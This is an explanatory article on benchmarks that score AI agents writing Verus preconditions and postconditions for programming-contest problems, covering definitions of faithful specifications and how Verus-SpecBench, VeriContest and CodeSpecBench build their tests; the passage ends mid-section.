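# Scoring AI agents that write formal specifications from programming problems

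## What a formal specification is and what it guarantees

A formal specification is a description of what a program should do, written in a logic that a machine can check. It usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs that the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for a given input. The computer scientist Tony Hoare published the idea in 1969. Specialists have written specifications by hand ever since, mostly for software in which a mistake would be very expensive.

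One way to test whether AI can write formal specifications is to give a model a programming problem in ordinary English and score the precondition and postcondition it returns. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) does this with 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces, and *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) with 1,006 problems from Codeforces and LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews. The tasks in both papers use Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust against a specification.

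### A short function in Verus

Verus is a verifier, a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification for every allowed input. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues presented it in *Verus* (2023) as a tool in which programmers write specifications and proofs in Rust itself. The function below, adapted from the chapter *Preconditions (requires clauses)* in the official Verus guide, multiplies a number by eight using three additions.

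```rust
fn octuple(x: i8) -> (y: i8)
    requires -16 <= x < 16,
    ensures y == 8 * x,
{
    let a = x + x;
    let b = a + a;
    b + b
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The function needs a precondition because the type `i8` holds only whole numbers from −128 to 127. Without one, Verus reports a possible overflow at the first addition, since an input of 100 would give 200. Limiting x to the range from −64 to 63 fixes the first addition, but Verus then reports the same error at the second. All three sums fit only when x is from −16 to 15.

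Any code that calls the function must satisfy its precondition. If another part of the program contains the call `octuple(20)`, Verus reports an error there. The postcondition is the only fact about the result that callers may rely on. Without it, Verus could not prove in the calling code that `octuple(10)` equals 80, even though it does, because Verus checks each function separately and uses only the specifications of the others, not their bodies.

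Verus uses Z3, an automatic logic solver, to do the proving. Roughly, Verus builds a formula that is true only if some allowed input leads to an overflow or a wrong result, and Z3 looks for values that would make it true. Verification succeeds when Z3 establishes that there are none. Z3 can handle simple arithmetic on its own, but according to the Verus overview it usually cannot do a proof by induction, so the programmer has to write out the steps. A failed verification is therefore weak evidence against the code, since the proof may simply be incomplete. All of this happens before the program runs, and Verus then removes the specification and the proof from the finished program.

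### What a successful verification proves

Write P(x) for the precondition, Q(x, y) for the postcondition and f for the program. A successful verification proves one statement:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds.

For `octuple`, the proof covers 32 inputs, which anyone could test one by one. If a program takes a list of 200,000 numbers, testing can reach only a tiny fraction of the allowed lists, but a proof still covers all of them.

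That statement doesn't mention what the user intended. If the user wanted a function that multiplies by seven, `octuple` would still verify, because it meets its specification. If the postcondition is only that y is even, `octuple` meets it, and so does a function that always returns 0. A careless precondition can do worse. If it requires x to be both above 5 and below 3, no input satisfies it, so the statement is true of any program and Verus will accept even a nonsensical one. An overly strict specification is easier to notice because correct programs fail. For example, if the postcondition also demands a positive result, the correct `octuple` fails because it returns a negative number for a negative input. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a verifier may certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak, and that a correct program may fail to verify if the specification is too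 strong.

The proof also has more technical gaps. Verus's `assume` command makes the solver accept a claim without proof, so a programmer can use `assume(false)` to "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5. A finished proof should not contain this command. Programmers can also tell Verus to skip checking a function's body, as they commonly do for input and output. Preconditions and postconditions like the ones above don't limit running time, so a program can meet them and still be too slow to be useful.

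### Writing the specification, the code and the proof

Verified programming thus involves three separate jobs: generating the specification, the code and the proof. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) and Xie and colleagues call these SpecGen, CodeGen and ProofGen.

A very easy Codeforces problem, "Watermelon", shows how they differ. Two friends want to cut a watermelon weighing w kilos into two parts, each weighing a positive, even number of kilos. The program must print YES if they can and NO otherwise. The copy of the statement at BJTU, a Beijing university, gives the input limit as 1 ≤ w ≤ 100.

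That limit is the precondition. A natural postcondition is that the output is YES exactly when there are two positive even numbers a and b with a + b = w. The solution in the USACO Guide, a training site for programming contests, instead prints YES if w is even and greater than 2, so the proof has to show that the two conditions are equivalent. If w is even and greater than 2, then 2 and w − 2 are positive even numbers that add up to w. Conversely, the sum of two positive even numbers is always even and at least 4.

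Suppose the postcondition omits the word "positive". For w = 2, the pair 0 and 2 becomes acceptable, so the postcondition requires YES when the right answer is NO. The correct program then fails verification, and an incorrect program that prints YES for every even w, including 2, passes.

Harder problems need longer proofs. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the program must find the first and last position of a number in a sorted list. The code runs two binary searches, and the proof must include loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop.

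Once the specification is fixed, a verifier can check the other two jobs by accepting or rejecting the code with its proof. It can also detect syntax and type errors in the specification itself, but as *Beyond Type-checking* points out, a condition free of both can still express the wrong relation between input and output. The omission in the watermelon example is an error of this kind. Models are also better at some of the three jobs than others. The strongest model that Xie and colleagues tested scored 97.51% on code, 57.16% on specifications and 13.82% on proofs.

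### Why specification writing became a research question

When people wrote the code, the obvious obstacle to verified software was the proof. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes how the obstacle is shifting to the missing specification as AI gets better at writing code and proofs. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) notes that models have few training examples because formal specifications are rare in real software and take a lot of work to write.

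Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research set out the case in a March position paper, *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026). He writes that the coding assistants of 2021 suggested a few lines at a time, and developers read each suggestion before accepting it. Coding agents now write whole features, and many users never look at the code. The code usually looks right, which makes its errors harder to spot. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and he argues that closing it matters more than generating better code.

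Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every repeated number. A typical model picks the first reading. A user who meant the second could write a postcondition: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. This settles which reading is meant, but it doesn't constrain order or repetition in the result, so it also accepts [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4].

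The central problem in the paper is that one can test code against a specification but has nothing comparable to test the specification against, since the intention exists only in the user's head. Expert reviewers can miss flaws in a specification. Lahiri cites one that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repetitions. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

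Early evidence that AI can help is encouraging but limited. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from large Java projects. In another study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time when a tool first had them approve or reject a few proposed tests, against 40% without it. Lahiri co-authored both studies, and he acknowledges that most of the work so far concerns self-contained functions, without the shared state and outside dependencies of real systems. His use of "specification" also includes ordinary tests, which are less demanding than preconditions and postconditions for a verifier.

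Lahiri distinguishes between two tasks. One is finding out what a user wants when a request is incomplete, such as "remove duplicates". The other is translating an already complete text into logic, which is usually called autoformalization. Agarwal and colleagues use that term for what their benchmark measures, and it fits because a contest statement is supposed to be complete. Doing well on such problems therefore shows that a model can translate a stated intention, but not that it can find out what a user wants when the request is incomplete.

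### How Codeforces judges a solution

Contest problems are attractive because their organisers have already had to define the intended behaviour in every odd case to judge thousands of programs fairly. A Codeforces problem consists of a statement, limits on the input, limits on time and memory, and some sample inputs with their outputs. Contestants who find the statement ambiguous can ask the jury about it during the contest. Each problem also has materials that contestants do not see.

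A validator is a program that decides whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. The Codeforces guide to validators requires one for every problem. Its example reads a file piece by piece, checks that each number is within its limits, and stops with an error even at a misplaced space. A validator is in effect a precondition written as an ordinary program, except that it also checks layout.

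The checker is the counterpart for outputs. Many problems have several correct answers, so the site cannot simply compare a contestant's output with the jury's. The checker guide by the Codeforces user Zlobober uses the example of finding the heaviest path between two points of a network. The checker confirms that the contestant's output is a path between those points, adds up its weight, and compares the total with that of the jury's path. If the contestant's path is heavier, the verdict is "Fail", which means the jury's own answer was wrong. A postcondition has no jury's answer to compare with, so it has to state that no possible path is heavier than the output. This is one reason a specification can be harder to write than a checker.

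The official tests are inputs with accepted outputs. Under the default Codeforces rules, posted by the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, a program runs on a small set of tests called pretests during the contest and on the main set only afterward. According to the site's shorter rules, there are usually 2 to 10 pretests, and they typically leave out the largest inputs and the corner cases.

Hacks exploit this weakness. A contestant whose solution has passed the pretests may lock it, which prevents further changes, and then read the solutions of others in the same "room", a random group of about 40 contestants. A contestant who spots a mistake submits an input that should make the other program fail. The validator checks the input first, and the site ignores the attempt if the input breaks the rules. Otherwise the site runs the program on it. A successful hack earns 100 points and an unsuccessful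 one loses 50, which discourages careless guessing. According to the user guide by qwexd, some rounds instead end with a 12-hour phase in which anyone may hack any solution, without points. The site then runs all solutions again with the new tests added.

In *Codehacks*, Hort and Moonen (2025) counted just over a million hack attempts up to November 2024. About 40% succeeded, most by forcing a wrong output and most of the rest by making the program too slow. About 15% of all attempts failed because the input was invalid. These invalid inputs are useful for testing a precondition, because the official tests contain only inputs that it should accept.

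### Agents and pass@1

An agent here is a language model that can use tools and revise its work. The agents that Agarwal and colleagues tested could read and edit files, run commands and consult the Verus documentation. They could also check a draft against a few sample cases, read the error messages and try again before submitting a final version.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves with a single submission, though an agent may rewrite its specification many times before submitting. In Verus-SpecBench, the set of 581 tasks, a submission passes only if it classifies every test case correctly, so a specification that gets one case wrong scores the same as one that does not compile.

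## When a specification matches the intended behaviour

Problem statements are written in prose and specifications in logic, so a benchmark needs a definition of when the two match. Agarwal and colleagues define a match in terms of sets.

### Intended pairs and accepted pairs

Take every pair (x, y) in which x is a valid input and y is a correct output for x, according to the problem statement. Call the set of these pairs R_I, with I for "informal". Then take every pair that the formal specification accepts, meaning that x satisfies the precondition and y satisfies the postcondition for that x. Call this set R_F. The specification is

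- sound if R_F ⊆ R_I, so that it accepts nothing that the statement rules out;
- complete if R_I ⊆ R_F, so that it accepts everything that the statement allows;
- faithful if it is both, so that R_F = R_I.

In the watermelon problem, leaving out the word "positive" violates both conditions. R_F then contains the incorrect pair (2, YES) and lacks the correct pair (2, NO). The definitions also cover problems with several correct answers, because R_I may contain many pairs with the same x.

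Agarwal and colleagues apply soundness and completeness separately to the precondition and the postcondition, so a specification can go wrong in four ways. A precondition is sound if it accepts only valid inputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. A postcondition is sound if, for every valid input, it accepts only correct outputs, and complete if it accepts all the correct ones. The postcondition isn't judged on invalid inputs, because the problem statement doesn't define a correct output for them.

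### Four errors in one search problem

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the four errors with a small search problem. The input is a sorted array of n integers, with n from 1 to 200,000, and an integer k. The program must print the leftmost position at which k occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if k does not occur. In simplified Verus notation, a faithful specification looks like this:

```rust
// precondition
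arr.len() == n && 1 <= n <= 200_000
&& forall|i, j| 0 <= i <= j < n ==> arr[i] <= arr[j]

// postcondition
if pos == -1 {
    forall|i| 0 <= i < n ==> arr[i] != k
} else {
    0 <= pos < n && arr[pos] == k
    && forall|i| 0 <= i < pos ==> arr[i] != k
}
```

The symbol `==>` means "implies". The `forall` line in the precondition means that the elements are sorted, with none larger than a later one. The postcondition allows an answer of −1 only if no element equals k. Any other answer must be a position that holds k, with no k before it.

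Each row of the following table changes one part of this specification and leaves the rest alone.

| Error | Fault in the specification | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete precondition | Requires each element to be strictly larger than the one before | Array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with k = 20: valid, but the precondition rejects it |
| Unsound precondition | Checks only the length of the array | Array 3, 2, 3 with k = 2: unsorted, but the precondition accepts it |
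| Incomplete postcondition | Lacks the −1 case | Array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with k = 24 and output −1: correct, but the postcondition rejects it |
| Unsound postcondition | Lacks the "leftmost" condition | Array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with k = 20 and output 3: wrong, since the answer is 1, but the postcondition accepts it |

Requiring strictly increasing elements is an easy mistake to make, because the two versions of the precondition differ only on sorted arrays with repeated values. Similarly, the postcondition without "leftmost" gives the right verdict whenever k occurs at most once. Each of the four tests catches only the fault in its own row, so a benchmark that lacked one type of test would accept one of these faulty specifications.

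Whether a formula is faithful depends on the problem statement. If the problem asked for any position of k, the outputs 2 and 3 would also be correct. The postcondition without "leftmost" would then be faithful, and the one in the listing would be incomplete.

### What each error costs

A binary search that stops as soon as it finds k can return the wrong index. On the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with k = 20, it checks the middle element first and returns 2, but the right answer is 1, the index of the first 20.

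A programmer could still prove this program correct against the postcondition without "leftmost", because position 2 does hold k. The proof would also succeed with the strictly increasing precondition, because an array without repeats holds k in at most one position, which is then the leftmost. Either an unsound postcondition or an incomplete precondition can therefore allow the same wrong program to be proved correct.

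With the incomplete precondition, the guarantee is true but too narrow, since it covers only arrays without repeats. A verified caller might reveal the gap, because Verus would require a proof that the caller's array has no repeats. Unverified code can pass in an array with repeats and get a wrong answer without any warning.

The other two errors prevent correct code from meeting the specification. If the postcondition lacks the −1 case, no output is acceptable when k is missing from the array, so no program can meet the specification.

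Dropping sortedness from the precondition is less drastic. Agarwal and colleagues include a verified binary search for this problem, and its proof relies on sortedness to narrow the search. When the middle element is smaller than k, for example, everything to its left must be smaller too, so the program can ignore that part. This reasoning fails on an unsorted array. Given 3, 2, 3 and k = 2, the search finds the 2 in the middle, moves left to look for an earlier one and finds a 3. In a sorted array, a 3 at the start would rule out any 2 after it, so the program returns −1, but the postcondition requires 1. The binary search therefore cannot be verified against this specification, although it is correct for every input that the statement allows. A slower program that checks every element from left to right still can be, since it doesn't depend on the order.

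*Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) describes a function that computes the largest prime factor of n. Its programmer assumes that n is greater than 1 and not prime. A model wrote a postcondition for the function but no precondition, so CrossHair, an automatic verifier for Python, reported a bug at n = 1, even though the code was correct for every permitted n.

A specification can omit one of the problem's constraints and still let the correct program verify. For example, a precondition that leaves out 1 ≤ n accepts the empty array, but the binary search returns −1 on that input, as the postcondition requires. The specification is still unfaithful to the problem, and it would fail a benchmark whose tests include an empty array.

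An unsound postcondition lets wrong code verify, and an incomplete one blocks correct code. The effects are reversed for preconditions. A precondition that accepts too many inputs can block correct code, and one that accepts too few can let wrong code through. Agarwal and colleagues link verifying wrong code to unsound specifications and blocking correct code to incomplete ones, which is right for postconditions but not for preconditions.

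### Specifications that accept everything or nothing

Either condition is easy to satisfy without the other. A postcondition that is always true is complete because it accepts every correct output, but it also accepts every incorrect one, so any program that finishes without a fault verifies against it. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues point out in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) that such a postcondition counts as correct if the only test is whether it holds for the outputs of a correct program. Lahiri adds in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) that proving correct code against it would not reveal the problem either.

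A postcondition that is always false is sound, because it accepts no wrong output. But it is useless, because no program can meet it if the precondition allows at least one input.

A precondition that is always true is complete, but the program must then handle every input the data types permit, including unsorted input. A precondition that is always false, such as one that contradicts itself, is sound, but every program then verifies.

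R_F is empty if either the precondition or the postcondition is always false. However, every program verifies when the precondition is always false, while no program verifies when the postcondition is always false. R_F alone cannot distinguish these two cases, which is a good reason to test the precondition and the postcondition separately.

Specifications close to these extremes do occur. In the collection that Lahiri examined in 2024, a specification for counting certain substrings required only that the count not be negative. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite extreme. The task is to replace every full stop in an internet address with a full stop in square brackets. A model's postcondition required the right result but also required that it contain no full stops. The right result contains three, so the postcondition rejects every output.

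Testing a specification only on correct code, or only on faulty code, can inflate its score. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, cite an earlier result for GPT-5 on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. Of the GPT-5 specifications that raised no false alarms on correct code, only 39.5% rejected every mutant (a deliberately faulty version of the program). In their own evaluation, Dai and colleagues count a specification as correct only if it passes both kinds of test.

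### Conflicting uses of "sound" and "complete"

Papers in this field define "sound" and "complete" differently. Dai and colleagues use the words as Agarwal and colleagues do. In VeriContest, however, Xie and colleagues call a specification sound if every correct solution satisfies it, and complete if all code that satisfies it is a correct solution. For postconditions, this reverses the definitions above, but for preconditions it agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' usage. An early postcondition for the VeriContest problem about the first and last position of a number accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Xie and colleagues call that postcondition incomplete, but it is unsound by the definitions above.

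The mismatch arises because one can treat a specification as a set of accepted programs instead of a set of accepted pairs. More programs meet the specification when its postcondition accepts more outputs, but fewer do when its precondition accepts more inputs, because each program then has more cases to handle. Moving from pairs to programs therefore swaps the two words when they describe preconditions, but not when they describe postconditions.

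*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 tasks in the language Lean, calls a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs. A sound postcondition therefore accepts only correct outputs, but a sound precondition accepts every valid input. In one example, the program removes the element at index k from an array, so k must be smaller than the array's size. A model might instead require k to be smaller than the size minus one, which wrongly excludes the last element. *VERINA* calls this precondition unsound, while Agarwal and colleagues' definition makes it incomplete.

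Richter and Wehrheim also define soundness in terms of programs, but they call a specification sound if every violation a verifier finds is a real bug. Correct programs must then always pass, which Xie and colleagues also require. As a result, VERINA and VeriContest use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses for both preconditions and postconditions.

The table shows which word each paper uses for each property.

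| Source | Postcondition accepts every correct output | Postcondition rejects every wrong output | Precondition accepts every valid input | Precondition rejects every invalid input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | complete | sound | complete | sound |
| Ye and colleagues | complete | sound | sound | complete |
| Xie and colleagues | sound | complete | complete | sound |
| Richter and Wehrheim | sound | complete | complete | sound |
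| Endres and colleagues | correct | bug-complete | not covered | not covered |
| Lahiri (2024) | correct or sound | complete | not covered | not covered |
| Chen and colleagues | correct | complete | correct | complete |

The papers differ in more than vocabulary. Endres and colleagues, like Richter and Wehrheim, test whether a postcondition accepts the output of one reference program. If a problem has several correct answers, a postcondition that accepts only the reference program's answer passes this test but is incomplete, because it rejects the other correct answers. Chen and colleagues also use a single reference output for each input, but they tried to avoid this difficulty by leaving out 147 of their 2,494 problems because these seemed to allow more than one answer.

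### Why no proof can establish a match with the intention

An automatic solver can sometimes prove that two specifications are equivalent, because both are formulas. But it cannot compare a formula with R_I, which nobody has written down in logic. Lahiri's 2024 paper states that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user meant.

Every evaluation therefore needs a substitute for R_I. Ye and colleagues use a reference specification for each task, so a proof can in principle show that a model's specification is equivalent to the reference. People had to check by reading that the reference matches the problem description, because the proof does not cover that step.

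Agarwal and colleagues use test cases instead. Each case records whether a particular input is valid or a particular output is correct. A specification that gets even one case wrong is unfaithful, but getting any finite number of cases right cannot show that R_F and R_I are the same. In the search problem, a postcondition could drop the "leftmost" condition only for arrays of more than 150,000 elements, and every test with a shorter array would miss the error.

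The substitutes can also contain mistakes. Lahiri's 2024 paper checks specifications for basic Python problems that other researchers had translated into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In one test, those researchers had miscopied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed. They had also labelled the flawed specification for common elements "strong", along with one for the largest difference between any two elements of a list. The second specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so for the list 1, 4 it accepts 100 as well as the right answer, 3.

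### Statements with more than one reading

The definition of faithfulness assumes that the statement determines a single R_I, but an ambiguous statement has a different R_I for each reading. Endres and colleagues give the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list, which has two readings, and show a postcondition that GPT-4 wrote for each. The readings agree on lists without repeats, so tests with such lists cannot reveal which reading a specification follows.

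A compromise between the readings doesn't help. A specification that accepts both [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4] for the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may be complete under either reading, but it is unsound under both because each reading allows only one of those outputs. A specification that accepts only outputs that are correct under both readings accepts nothing for this list.

An ambiguity can also affect only one corner case. Dai and colleagues discuss a HumanEval task that asks whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first. The description doesn't cover an empty second word. The model Qwen3.6-Flash produced 22 valid specifications in 30 attempts. Thirteen were equivalent and required the answer "true" when the first word was "abc" and the second was empty. Two others, also equivalent to each other, required "false". The benchmark's reference solution returns "true",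 so a scorer that relies on it would count "false" as an error, even though the description allows either answer. The model's majority answer isn't reliable evidence of what the author meant either. When the model wrote the specification in two specially constructed languages, all ten valid attempts in one required "true" and eight of ten in the other required "false".

The only way to settle such a case is to ask someone who knows the intention. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, do not assume that a sentence has one authoritative translation. Their tool, Monty, can look for a case on which two plausible translations disagree and ask the user to decide. One example is a sentence about a Java method that inserts an element into a list: if the index is valid, the value at that index after the insertion will be the inserted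 element. Two candidate translations differ only when the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing object. In the experiments, a program with access to the right answer replaced the user.

Codeforces problems have an advantage here because the validator and checker together are a working version of R_I. If either departs from the written statement, a specification that correctly follows the statement can still fail the tests.

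## How contest problems become specification tasks

A benchmark that scores specifications with test cases needs valid and invalid inputs to test the precondition, and correct and wrong outputs to test the postcondition. Official contest tests supply only valid inputs with accepted outputs. Verus-SpecBench takes the missing cases from Codeforces hacks. VeriContest gets wrong outputs by altering correct programs, and CodeSpecBench collects them from faulty programs that language models wrote.

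### Sorting hacks by their verdicts

Agarwal and colleagues started with about 10,000 problems from all Codeforces contests up to December 2025. They removed problems from contests held before the site had hacks. They also removed problems with floating-point numbers (the usual computer format for fractions), because Verus cannot reason about them. For each remaining problem, they collected the official tests and all the hacks.

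Codeforces has already judged every hack. The validator checked whether the input was valid, and if it was, the attacked program ran on it and the checker tested whether the output was correct. These verdicts determine which of four test sets a case belongs to.

| Case | Input goes to | Input with output goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Official test | valid inputs | correct outputs |
| Hack with an input that the validator rejected | invalid inputs | – |
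| Hack with a valid input and an output that the checker accepted | valid inputs | correct outputs |
| Hack with a valid input and an output that the checker rejected | valid inputs | wrong outputs |

In Codeforces problem 1027C, for example, each input file holds several lists of stick lengths. From each list, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. If several choices tie, the program may print any of them. The problem statement guarantees that every list allows at least one rectangle.

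In one hack, the attacked program chose sticks of length 9, 9, 15 and 15, which form a rectangle with P²/S of about 17.1. But the same list contains four sticks of length 1, which form a square with P²/S of 16, the lowest possible value. The validator accepted the input and the checker rejected the output, so the case provides both a valid input and a wrong output.

Failed hacks are also useful when a problem has several correct answers. A program that passes the hack's test may have printed a different correct answer from the jury's, and that output can reveal a postcondition that accepts only the jury's answer.

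Some successful hacks supply only an input. According to qwexd, the verdict "Successful hacking attempt" also covers programs that run out of time, and a program that is stopped before it finishes leaves no complete output for the checker to evaluate.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the attacked programs as having passed all official tests, but under the default Codeforces rules these programs have passed only the pretests. The contestants who wrote them still believed they were correct, so the wrong outputs reflect mistakes that people really make. An invalid hack earns nothing, so most of the invalid inputs presumably come from contestants who mistyped something or misread the rules.

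### Malformed and incomplete files

Some inputs that the validator rejected are malformed, with a word in place of a number or the wrong number of values on a line. Parsing would fail on these inputs before the precondition could be checked, so Agarwal and colleagues discard them. They identify these cases by searching for certain patterns in the message Codeforces gives for each rejection.

They give three examples for the stick problem. One file begins with the word "hello" where the number of lists should be, so they discard it. Another contains a stick of length −1, and they keep it because it is well formed but breaks a stated limit. In the third, every stick has a different length, so no rectangle is possible. They keep this file too, because it tests whether the precondition includes the guarantee about rectangles. That guarantee is easy to overlook because it isn't a simple limit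 on a number.

Contestants often submit the same hack against different programs, so Agarwal and colleagues remove duplicates. They also drop any test that Codeforces shows only in part, as it does with very large files. This makes some limits hard to test. For example, the stick problem allows at most a million sticks per file, so an input that breaks this limit has to list more than a million numbers.

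### Turning text into typed values

Codeforces tests are text files, but a Verus specification works on typed values such as lists of integers. A coding agent therefore chose data types for each problem and wrote a parser that turns the text into typed values and a printer that turns the values back into text. The agent was the model gpt5.3-codex running in SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model edit files and run commands.

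For the stick problem, the agent gave the input two fields. The field `sticks` holds the lists of stick lengths, and `ns` holds the number of sticks in each list. The output is a sequence of rectangles, each of four whole numbers.

A file with the single list 7, 2, 2, 7 becomes `ns` = [4] and `sticks` = 7, 2, 2, 7. The number of lists, which is on the first line of the file, has no field because the printer can count the lists.

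A faulty parser could silently change a test, for example by dropping part of the input. To guard against this, Agarwal and colleagues require a round trip. If t is the text of a test, R is the parser and P is the printer, then

P(R(t)) = t

must hold byte for byte for every test they keep. For tests of the postcondition, the output must pass the same check. When a test fails, the agent sees the failure and revises its programs. If it never succeeds, Agarwal and colleagues discard the attempt.

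The round trip proves that the typed values contain everything in the text, since the printer could not otherwise restore it. It doesn't prove that each value is in the right field, because the text would still match if the parser swapped two numbers and the printer swapped them back. A parser that stored the whole file as one string would also pass, although the resulting type would be very awkward for writing a specification.

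The types can also allow values that no well-formed file contains. In the stick problem, `ns` could give a length of 4 for a list of five sticks. A careful precondition rules this out, but no test checks whether it does. The corresponding text file would have the wrong number of values on a line, and Agarwal and colleagues discard such files.

### The 581 tasks

After conversion, Agarwal and colleagues kept a problem only if each of its four test sets had at least five tests. If a set had more than 200, they kept a random 200. They then drew 581 of the remaining problems, balancing difficulty and topic.

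| Test set | Median tests per problem | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid inputs | 12 | 21 |
| Valid inputs | 97 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs | 29 | 55 |
| Correct outputs | 93 | 78 |

The sets of valid inputs and correct outputs are larger because they include the official tests. Invalid inputs are the scarcest, and at least half of the problems have 12 or fewer.

Codeforces rates each problem's difficulty on a scale that starts at 800. The median rating of the 581 problems is 1200 and the mean is 1289. The hardest is rated 2700, but most lie between 900 and 1499. In 489 of the 581 problems, every input has exactly one correct output. The other 92 allow several answers for at least some inputs, so their postconditions have to describe a set of outputs.

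### What the agent receives

The agent works in a folder that contains the problem statement and a partly completed Verus file. The file defines the data types and contains two empty functions. `pre_spec` takes an input and must return true if the input is valid. `post_spec` takes an input and an output and must return true if the output is correct.

The agent fills in the two functions and can add helper functions, but it doesn't write a program that solves the problem. It can also write short proofs to help Verus decide whether the specification accepts a particular test. The evaluator rejects any submission that changes the data types or the parts of the file that run the tests.

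The folder also holds the Verus documentation, the source code of Verus and of the evaluator, and a completed specification for another problem. In almost 500 lines of instructions, Verus experts define soundness and completeness, suggest an order of work, and warn that a postcondition that always returns true will almost certainly fail. Agarwal and colleagues supply all this so that failures reflect the difficulty of writing specifications rather than unfamiliarity with Verus.

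At any time, the agent can run a command that checks its draft against three visible tests and reports any errors. The specification should accept all three. The agent sees no invalid inputs or wrong outputs, so a specification that accepts everything passes the visible tests. The command can therefore reveal syntax errors and some conditions that are too strict, but the agent has to find missing conditions by reading the problem statement.

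The attempt ends when the agent submits its specification or reaches a limit of $2.50, 75 minutes or 400 calls to the model. The evaluator then runs the hidden tests as well.

### VeriContest: proved solutions and reference specifications

Xie and colleagues wanted each problem to have a reference specification, a correct program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Four experts began by writing all three by hand for 91 problems, 81 from LeetCode and 10 from Codeforces. They submitted each program to the contest site and checked each proof with Verus. They avoided specifications that prescribe a particular algorithm, since any correct method should be accepted.

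A coding agent, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex, then expanded the set to 1,006 problems. It could consult proof templates and reusable lemmas from the hand-written examples. It first screened each problem for features that Verus does not support, partly by checking five highly rated user solutions. For each problem that passed, it wrote a specification from the description, a program based on users' solutions, and a proof. If the proof was incomplete after 20 minutes, an expert gave the agent advice or finished the proof by hand. Xie and colleagues dropped the problem if the proof was still incomplete after another 20 minutes.

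| Stage | LeetCode | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 3,106 | 548 |
| Excluded by screening | 2,153 | 141 |
| Attempted | 953 | 407 |
| Not verified in time | 231 | 123 |
| Accepted | 722 | 284 |

The LeetCode column covers every problem available without a paid subscription in March. Xie and colleagues considered only Codeforces problems rated 1900 or below and screened 548 of 6,062.

At least two of six experts independently reviewed each problem, and a third person compared their verdicts. The review averaged about seven minutes per problem. In total, 132 of the 1,006 specifications needed correction. The expert review of the agent's work caught 45 of them. Xie and colleagues then ran postconditions on deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 more faulty specifications. A closer reading of the postconditions they couldn't run this way revealed another 13, and a review of the preconditions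 found the last 14.

One of the corrected specifications belongs to LeetCode problem 1276, which asks how many burgers of two kinds would use up a given supply of tomato and cheese slices. The program returns two numbers, or an empty list if there is no solution. The original postcondition allowed two numbers only if a solution existed, but it did not require them in that case, so a program could return an empty list every time. The reviewers disagreed at first, then replaced "if" with "if and only if". The proof could not have revealed the fault, because a correct program also satisfies a postcondition that is too weak.

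### Generated tests and mutants

Xie and colleagues write that neither LeetCode nor Codeforces publicly releases its hidden tests, so the researchers made their own. They had a language model write a program that generates inputs for each problem, together with a proof that every input satisfies the reference precondition. This guarantees valid inputs as long as the reference precondition is right. Some generators produce a broad variety of inputs, while others produce inputs designed to expose likely mistakes, such as inputs with duplicates, boundary values or the largest allowed size. The verified solution supplies the output for each input.

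This produced a median of 268.5 positive tests per problem, which between them run 99.6% of the lines in the verified solutions. The target for negative tests, which pair a valid input with a wrong output, was ten times as many. They come from three sources:

- A language model writes five versions of the correct program, each with a different kind of plausible mistake. Xie and colleagues keep a version only if it passes some of the positive tests and fails others.
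- A tool called cargo-mutants makes small changes to the code, such as swapping an operator or reversing a condition.
- If there are still too few wrong outputs, a program alters the correct ones directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list.

The median is 2,610 negative tests per problem. Problems with yes-or-no answers have fewer, because each input has only one wrong answer.

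The first two methods label an output as wrong if it differs from the reference program's output, so they could mislabel a correct output when a problem accepts more than one. Verus-SpecBench avoids this risk because its labels come from the Codeforces checker.

VeriContest has no invalid inputs, so Xie and colleagues compare a model's precondition with the reference precondition, by proof where possible. The models also work under different conditions from the agents in Verus-SpecBench. They receive the problem description, some starter code and one worked example, and they answer without running Verus or seeing feedback.

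### CodeSpecBench: a judge for inputs that models wrote

CodeSpecBench has one part based on single functions and another based on whole software projects. For the first, Chen and colleagues took 2,869 LeetCode problems from an existing collection and removed those that are not publicly accessible, leaving 2,494. The model writes the precondition and postcondition as two Python functions that raise an error when a condition fails.

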